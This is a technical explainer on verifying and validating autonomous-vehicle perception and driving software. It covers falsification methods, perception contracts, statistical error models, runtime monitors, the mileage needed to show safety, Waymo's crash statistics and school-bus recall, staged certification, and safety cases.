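Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked out a procedure for systems that use machine learning to classify what their sensors pick up. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake. Radar measures the distance to a stationary vehicle ahead, but only up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a neural network to recognise the vehicle in a camera image. The procedure has five steps:

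1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car stops in time.
2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. In these, perception decides whether the car crashes.
4. Search the images that belong to those conditions for ones that the real network misclassifies.
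5. Run the full simulation with those images to see whether the car crashes.

The first three steps involve only two numbers, a speed of up to 40 mph and a distance of up to 60 metres. In step 4, searching over raw images would be infeasible, because a 1,000 by 600 pixel colour image can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ forms. The team therefore varied only the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. In a sample of 1,000 combinations, one network, AlexNet, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

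Only some of the errors caused crashes, but a test of the network alone would have counted them all equally. A missed vehicle led to a collision at 25 mph and 40 metres, while at 28 mph and 50 metres the car still stopped in time. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the brake doesn't use the camera at that range.

Step 3 assumes that the always-wrong network is the worst case, but a detector that works intermittently can be more dangerous than one that never works. Corso and colleagues explain in their survey that the search can leave out conditions that are safe even with the always-wrong network, since no failure is possible there. Suppose the crosswalk car is 30 metres from the crossing at 25 mph, and a pedestrian will step into its lane in 3.5 seconds. A car that never detects the pedestrian is past the crossing after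 about 3.1 seconds, and one that always does has plenty of room to stop. But if the car detects the pedestrian, brakes at 4 metres per second squared for one second and then loses track of them, it arrives after 3.9 seconds and hits them. Step 3 would have excluded this encounter from the search.

Dreossi and colleagues present their method as a way to find failures and write that nobody can expect to prove such systems correct in general. A proof would need a verifier for both imaginary versions of the system and a way to cover every condition in which perception matters. They leave this to future work.

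### Training a detector on the errors that matter

Developers usually train a detector to make as few errors as possible on average. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, instead trained one to avoid the errors that lead to accidents. They calculated a risk $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ for each possible error $\epsilon$ in each state $s$, based on what the vehicle would probably do afterwards. They then added this risk to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$, where $\hat s$ is the detector's estimate of the state:

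$$\mathcal{L}_R(s,\hat s) = \mathcal{L}(s,\hat s) + \lambda\,\rho(s,\hat s - s).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the risk counts. The team also generated more training images of the states in which an error adds the most risk, given by

$$w(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0).$$

For an aircraft that has to avoid another, this weight is highest when there is just enough time to get out of the way. It is low when a collision is already unavoidable, because detecting the other aircraft no longer helps.

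The team tested a camera-based detector in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near-collision if the aircraft did nothing. Using both techniques reduced near-collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training. Most of that improvement came from the additional images, which alone achieved a 33% reduction. The paper describes the method as a design aid that doesn't guarantee safety, and a detector trained this way still needs the usual tests. If a system had ten times the permitted collision rate, a 37% reduction would still leave it at more than six times the permitted rate.

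### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what one component guarantees and what the next component may assume. If perception guarantees a condition $a$, and the controller guarantees the safety property $\psi$ whenever $a$ holds, the two together guarantee $\psi$. Separate teams can check the perception guarantee and the controller guarantee.

At the crosswalk, the perception system might be guaranteed to report any pedestrian in the car's path within half a second, and the controller to brake at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it receives the report. At 25 mph, the car travels up to 5.6 metres before the report and 7.8 metres while braking, so it stops within 13.4 metres. If the pedestrian is standing 15 metres ahead when the half-second begins, the car can't hit them. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it may need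 16 metres to stop and could hit the pedestrian. The contract therefore has to state that the road is dry, and someone has to check that it is.

Working out what the controller needs from perception can be difficult. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the condition $a$ from the rest of the system, without analysing the neural network. The condition concerns only the network's outputs, and if they meet it, the safety guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses conditions of this kind, called contracts, for aircraft that land by camera.

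But no real detector always meets an absolute condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts can't quantify how safe a system is when a component breaks them. If the detector is late once in 1,000 encounters, the contract guarantees safety in the other 999 but gives no information about the late one, so it can't by itself support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

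### A statistical model of perception errors

Researchers can also replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The team ran it on 11,108 images and sorted its heading estimates into three classes:

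| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, an aircraft that is heading straight gets the estimate "left" with probability 0.304 at each step. The controller reacts to the estimate, the aircraft moves, and the model draws a new estimate. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. It depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large to verify formally.

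The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the table. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But the data show only, with 95% confidence, that it happens in less than 0.14% of cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for limited data, but they left out errors that never occurred in the data. That calculation was also much slower and couldn't handle more than four steps in two hours.

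The conditions in which someone took the images matter too. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the images in a dataset are dark, the overall accuracy is 72.6%, which is wrong for both day and night. They therefore built a separate model for each condition and chained the models together. If $A_1$ contains the probabilities of getting through the first stretch and ending in each state, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the failure probabilities of the two stretches from each starting state, then the failure probabilities for the whole route are

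$$b = b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

The aircraft can fail on the first stretch, or survive it and fail on the second, which it starts from wherever the first ended. Further rules bound the risk even when the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown.

### Why component figures do not simply multiply

These models draw each error independently of the last, given the state of the aircraft, but real errors often persist. If a pedestrian's dark coat blends into the background in one camera frame, it will probably do so in the next.

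Suppose the crosswalk car's detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame in 1,000 and the camera takes ten frames per second. Ten misses in a row mean that the car drives 11 metres without detecting the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability that this happens in a given second is

$$(10^{-3})^{10} = 10^{-30}.$$

If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, it is

$$10^{-3} \times 0.9^9 \approx 4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

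Both detectors have the same error rate per frame. But suppose every encounter has one critical second, and the car hits the pedestrian whenever the detector misses all ten frames in that second. The second detector then causes almost 4,000 times as many collisions as the claim allows. A test on separate, shuffled images can't distinguish the two detectors, so the developer has to test on continuous recordings and measure how long the misses last.

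Errors can also depend on combinations of road users. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a method that analyzes separately how each participant in a traffic scene could cause a failure, then merges the results. Simple merging, such as taking an average or a maximum, can miss failures that involve several participants. For example, a parked van and a pedestrian in plain view may each be harmless, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van is dangerous. The method therefore learns a correction from runs of the full simulation. This found more failures in a complex driving environment, but it still required running the whole system in addition to testing components.

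### How much a proof can cover

The statistical model treats the neural network as a black box. Some researchers have instead proved properties of a vehicle and its network together. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a light aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. It is hard to define the set of images the proof should cover, because nobody can write a formula that describes every picture that looks like a runway.

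They trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two other numbers that represent other variation. They then connected the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of an image's 128 pixels, which is few enough for existing verification tools. The team divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the tool calculated the full range of steering commands that any generated image could cause, and the team used this range to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

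The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis could not guarantee safety for some cells in which the aircraft starts near the edge and points away from the centreline.

The results in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) required major simplifications. The researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, which cut the number of values per image from 216,000 to 128. They also replaced their original generator with a simpler one. Judging by its layer sizes, it has about 230,000 parameters, while real perception networks have millions or billions, according to Watson and colleagues.

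The guarantee also covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues took the controller they verified from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020). They report that this earlier work also found sequences of image noise that made a neural network steer the aircraft off the runway. Both results can be true because the generator doesn't produce that kind of noise, but a reader who saw only the proof might think the aircraft could never leave the runway.

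Staying on the runway is also a fairly weak requirement, since the edges are 10 metres from the centre. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In a test in *SAVER* (2024) with random noise on every pixel, the aircraft started 5 metres off-centre. After 100 metres of taxiing, the probability that it was within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%.

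Verification tools have improved since then. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the generator with a model that also takes physical quantities such as lighting as inputs. They can therefore state which conditions their guarantee covers, and an assessor could compare those conditions with the ODD. The model reproduces camera images more faithfully than the earlier generators, some of which have 130 times as many parameters.

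They also combined several methods in one procedure. It first looks for failures by random simulation, which takes little computation, and uses the more computationally demanding proof techniques only on what remains. On a benchmark for emergency braking with grayscale images, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting conditions unresolved. The new procedure resolved all of them, using the earlier generator. With colour images, for which nobody had reported results before, it resolved over 80%. "Resolved" means that the procedure either proved a group of starting conditions safe or found a failure in it, so the resolved share can include unsafe conditions.

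The 2026 results extend formal verification to colour images, but only in a single braking task, which is much simpler than city driving. Akinwande and colleagues trained their image model on simulated images, so the proof is subject to errors in both the simulator and the model.

### Monitors that are small enough to verify

If a driving system is too complex to prove safe, engineers can add a runtime monitor that stops the car when the main system is about to do something dangerous. They then have to verify only the monitor and the brakes and sensors it relies on. But a monitor normally needs its own perception software to detect whether the road is clear, and that software may be as hard to verify as the main system.

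*Certified Control* (2021), by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, proposes a way around this. The main system does the difficult work of finding evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only has to check that evidence. To show that the lane ahead is clear, for example, the main system can select a set of lidar readings. The monitor checks that the readings are far enough away and close enough together that no obstacle could be hidden between them. The main system can use any neural network to select the readings, because a bad selection fails the check. The monitor's code is short enough to verify formally.

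The paper calls this bundle of evidence a certificate, though no authority is involved. The proof covers only the check. If an object reflects no laser light, or the lidar returns a false distance, the monitor can approve a dangerous action even if its code has no faults.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a different kind of monitor on TaxiNet. It rejects an image if the network's neurons show a pattern of activity that tends to accompany large errors. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images, and the network classified the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. But according to the published tables, the monitor rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 images whose heading the network misclassified, about a third. It also rejected 840 images that the network had classified correctly.

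An aircraft can't stop every time the monitor rejects an image, so the system takes another image and aborts only after several rejections in a row. The published model sets this limit at ten. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million, and the paper reports a very small probability of aborting. But if the first image fails because of fog or a dirty lens, the next nine will probably fail too, so the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

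Unnecessary stops can themselves be dangerous. A taxiing aircraft can usually wait, but a car that brakes hard in moving traffic may be hit from behind. The Cruise car in San Francisco did its worst damage during a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. A developer who adds a monitor has to include the crashes it causes in the system's total.

### When one cause defeats both systems

Suppose the crosswalk car's main system fails once in 10,000 encounters, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. The car then hits a pedestrian in

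$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

of encounters, which is right at the limit. The calculation is correct only if the figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to encounters in which the main system has already failed. Those aren't typical encounters.

Suppose a tenth of the main system's failures happen in dense fog, which also blinds the monitor. In clear weather, the monitor still misses only 1 in 1,000 failures, but its overall miss rate is now

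$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \approx 0.1.$$

The collision rate rises to $10^{-5}$, a hundred times the limit. Even if only 1% of the failures happen in fog, the rate is about 11 times the limit. Improving the monitor's performance in clear weather would hardly change either result. The developer could add a sensor that works in fog, or exclude fog from the ODD and make sure the car recognises fog.

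The assumption of independence also determines how much testing the developer needs. The developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, and about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous situations. If the developer can assume independence and multiply the two rates, these 33,000 tests appear to support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million encounters. Testing that claim directly would take about 30 million encounters without a failure.

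Without that assumption, the developer has to test the monitor on 3,000 real failures of the main system. If the main system fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting them takes 30 million encounters, which eliminates the saving. In simulation, importance sampling or splitting can collect failures faster, but a sampler that misses the failures in fog will make the monitor look a hundred times better than it is.

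Using different hardware and different teams makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. A camera and a lidar work on different principles, yet heavy rain can affect both. Two networks with different designs may have been trained on the same recordings, none of which include a wheelchair user. An assessor should therefore ask how often the monitor misses actual failures of the main system, measured separately for each condition that could impair both.

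### Driving models with few components to test

Most of these methods need a point at which perception passes its results to the controller. An end-to-end driving model may not have one. It is a single neural network, or a set of networks trained together, that turns camera images into a steering command or a planned path. It may have no output that means "pedestrian", in which case engineers can't replace perception with a perfect version, write a contract for it or count its errors in a table.

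Some methods can still apply to end-to-end models. The proofs by Katz and colleagues and by Akinwande and colleagues treat everything between the image and the action as one network, so they don't depend on the steps in between, but the size of end-to-end models is a problem for them. A monitor can also check a planned path regardless of how the model produced it.

Developers have answered the objection in two main ways. One is to train the model as a whole but have it produce intermediate outputs that describe objects and road layout. Waymo described such a design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and argued that engineers can use these outputs to check the system while it drives. An assessor can measure the outputs, but if the part of the network that plans the path also receives other internal signals, it may act on those instead. The model could identify a pedestrian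 correctly in its intermediate outputs and still drive as if nobody were there. A guarantee about these outputs would therefore not carry over to the driving unless the developer showed that the planned path depends on them.

The other answer is to run a conventional system alongside the learned one. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end model with a classical safety system. This gives engineers familiar components to test, and they can improve the learned model without changing the safety system. The overall failure probability still depends on how often both fail at once. If they use the same cameras, glare may hide a pedestrian from both. Each new version of the learned model may also fail in different situations, so after every update the developer would have to measure again how often the safety system misses the model's failures.

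## Gathering evidence on real roads and in service

Evidence from real roads doesn't depend on how realistically a simulation models glare, brakes or pedestrians, and rare conditions occur at their real frequency. Real operation also tests parts of the service that a simulation of the car usually leaves out, such as the staff who advise the car remotely.

This evidence comes late because a developer can collect driverless miles only by putting driverless cars on the road, which is the decision the evidence is meant to support. Before then, test drivers sit behind the wheel and take over when a crash seems close, and engineers have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

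### How many miles without a death?

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The formula is the one for clean simulated runs, with miles in place of encounters:

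$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to complete a test that allows no deaths. A test planned to allow one death would take 435 million miles, and one planned to allow two would take 578 million.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

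The billions of miles apply to cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. For cars with 80% fewer deaths, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected, and fewer than one is expected here. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using this approximation with so few crashes. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

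Butler and Finelli (1993) had already reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which examined the failure rates that aviation requires. Supporting a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years on one computer. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by testing that they fail independently.

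Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence is $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is about 50%. Someone who needs confidence in a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe far more than a few thousand.

Road deaths are easier to measure than aviation failures because they are much more common. At 25 mph, the human-driver rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, some 270 times the aviation limit. A large fleet can test for a rate like that, but only once it is in service.

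### What 271 million driverless miles support

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now has such a fleet. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March. At that pace, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, with the human rate treated as exact.

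| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, but the journal results cover fewer miles. The latest, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, shows 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The injury result has hardly changed as the mileage has grown.

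Mileage on this scale can test a claim like the crosswalk one, which allows one collision per 20 million miles. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, and the 95% upper limit on that rate is one per 20.6 million miles. The comparison is rough because the crosswalk claim also covers collisions without injury, while Waymo's count includes pedestrians injured outside crosswalks.

The mileage is still too low to draw firm conclusions about deaths. Waymo says so and publishes no separate figure for them. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. If none were, the 95% upper limit would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If one was fatal, the limit would be 1.7. Even with no fatal crashes, then, the data would show only that the cars are roughly no worse than that benchmark,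 and couldn't support a claim of 80% or 90% fewer deaths. Showing that the cars meet the EU's indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would take about 600 million miles without a death, at an average of 20 mph.

The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths plausible, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo also points to a study that reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests show that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people made, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because those don't appear in human crashes.

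### Disputes over the human benchmark

All these reductions depend on an estimate of how often people crash. Kalra and Paddock warned that this rate is uncertain because people don't report every crash and because human driving and vehicles change over time.

**Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report even minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, while many crashes by human drivers never appear in police records. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers to account for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

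Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the injury. It labels the others "unknown", so the count of three serious crashes could be too low. Even with ten more, the reduction would still be 78%.

In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts every crash involving one of its cars, so Waymo compares its count with the rate for vehicles. Compared with the rate for crashes, an average fleet would look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles has the same problem. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it is a somewhat strict benchmark for a single fleet.

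The benchmark rate of injury crashes for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the local rates by where its cars drive. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation.

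The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The study doesn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone.

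Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries.

Waymo produced most of these comparisons, but it publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses that support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't rely on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results agree with Waymo's on which types have become less common, but this method can't show whether the total number of crashes has fallen.

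### Combining earlier evidence with miles

The RAND calculation leaves out any earlier evidence from simulating or inspecting the car. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor include that evidence without claiming more than it supports. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

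In a simple version, the assessor states only one prior belief, a probability $\theta$ that the death rate is at or below some low value $\varepsilon$. Many distributions fit that statement. The method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim, that the rate is no higher than $p$. This worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence is at least

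$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Let $p$ be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is ten times safer than people reaches 95% confidence after 76 million miles. One who is only 50% sure needs 300 million, slightly more than the RAND figure, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the miles required.

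The 90% is difficult to justify. If it comes from simulation, it depends on the credibility of the simulator. A single death also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because in the worst case the entire 90% is assigned to a death rate of zero, which the death rules out. The assessor can avoid this by stating a minimum rate above zero in advance, for example because some fatal crashes are the fault of other drivers and no car could avoid them.

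### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software, and none of those miles tested the next version. Waymo gives three reasons for pooling them: most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, smaller groups would have less statistical power, and researchers commonly pool data from different manufacturers when they study technologies such as automatic braking.

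Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious crashes over that distance, so a release with none is very probably safer than they are. But a release five times as dangerous as Waymo's average so far would still have a 26% chance of finishing without a serious crash. The data can therefore show that each release is safer than human drivers in terms of serious injuries, but they might not reveal a large deterioration from one release to the next.

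A new city raises the same difficulty. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but only over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 15% chance of having none. Even where data are plentiful, the benefit varies between cities. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, so an assessor can't apply one city's percentage to another.

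Waymo responds by shifting the claim from the car to the process that approves it. The company says it tests every candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment, and that good results on the road afterwards validate this process. A process with a good record deserves some trust, which the assessor could express as $\theta$ in the calculation above, but $\theta$ should also reflect the faults that the process let through.

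### Stopped school buses

One such fault appeared in 2025, when some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was extended. US drivers must generally stop for a bus showing these signals because children may be crossing.

Waymo's filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the cause. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and drove the car forward. The feature and the change were in different parts of the software, so testing either part separately might not have revealed the problem.

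Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes, and NPR reports that a student was still in the road during one of them.

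Because nobody was hit, the fault didn't appear in the crash statistics. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still break a rule that protects children. Simulation could have found the fault if the tests had included school buses and checked that the car stayed stopped until the bus's signals ended. Waymo didn't explain in its filing why the tests before release missed it.

The update didn't end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. A simulation of the driving software alone could not have reproduced the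 assistant's mistake, because it would not have included the assistant.

Waymo has said that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry has not yet established the causes, so the later incidents could involve the original fault, remote assistants or something else.

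Other faults emerged in service. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed and drove into floodwater, as Transport Topics (2026) reported. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. Another recall covered cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, and NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. In both cases, the company quickly reduced the risk by narrowing the ODD.

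### Approval in stages

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose making this kind of adjustment part of the approval itself. An authority would approve particular uses in particular contexts, rather than give a single yes or no, and revise the list as evidence comes in. Their model is drug regulation, where regulators first approve a medicine for limited use under close oversight, then allow more patients to receive it as the evidence grows.

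The proposal has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory, where engineers build a mathematical model of the system and look for weaknesses in the design. In transitional testing, the system runs in the real world under tight control, and testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find where it fails. In confirmatory testing, it operates within its approved uses and contexts under heavy monitoring, which the authority can gradually reduce. The system can go back a stage if something unexpected happens.

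One example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. At first, the designers don't know how likely the drone is to lose the connection, so they leave that probability as a variable in the model and calculate the risk for a range of values. Later tests supply the real value. The authority might then approve the drone for suburbs but not for a city centre, where buildings block the signal, until the designers add a better radio or safe landing places on roofs.

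Deploying cars in small stages at first would limit the harm from a bad design. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, and a car five times as dangerous would have about eleven. A pilot of that length would probably expose the dangerous car before it killed anyone, since even at five times the human death rate, about 0.5 deaths would be expected. But the pilot couldn't show that a good car causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock also favoured pilot studies, along with scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as knowledge grows. The Korea Herald reported that the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require continuous performance monitoring, which would supply some of the data.

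The comparison with medicine has limits. Participants in a drug trial agree to take part, but pedestrians near a test car usually have no say. Drug trials can assign patients at random to the new treatment or an alternative, while researchers studying robotaxis have to build their comparison with human drivers from police records and traffic estimates. A medicine also stays the same between trial stages, whereas a car's software may change every few weeks.

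The school-bus fault shows the trouble this last difference could cause. Waymo's cars already had permission to drive on streets with school buses when an update to another function changed how they behaved there. To catch that, an authority would have to reopen its approvals whenever the software changed. Repeating every stage for every release would greatly delay updates, including those that fix dangerous faults. Exempting minor updates would require someone to judge which ones are minor, and a change to how the car predicts other road users might not have looked like a change to how it treats school buses.

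## Building the safety case and having it assessed

A safety case combines evidence into one argument that a car is safe. Search results, probability estimates, component tests and crash records each support part of that claim. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), the overall claim is that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment.

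A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is whatever the developer has measured, proved or inspected. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what that reasoning relies on without proof. For example, sixty short stops on dry asphalt are evidence about brakes. They support a claim about pedestrian safety only if someone explains how braking distance affects collisions and why dry asphalt is representative.

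### A small safety case for the crosswalk car

The main claim is still that the car collides with a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters within its ODD. The developer can split real collisions into those the simulator can produce and those it can't:

$$P_{\text{real}} \le K\,P_{\text{sim}} + U.$$

Here $P_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated failure probability, $K$ is an upper bound on how many times more likely any simulated failing run is on the street than in the simulator, and $U$ is the probability of a collision that the simulator can't produce. Suppose $P_{\text{sim}}$ is at most $10^{-8}$ and $K$ is 5. The first term is then at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$, half the permitted rate, so the claim holds if $U$ is also at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

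| Evidence | What it supports | What the developer still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| A search of the current software finds no collision | The sampler did not overlook an easily found failure | The search did not get stuck, and it varied the right things |
| Importance sampling gives a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ | The limit on $P_{\text{sim}}$ | The sampler reached every important kind of failure |
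| Brake tests and recordings of real crosswalks | $K = 5$ | Rare behaviour, such as sprinting, is no more common than assumed |
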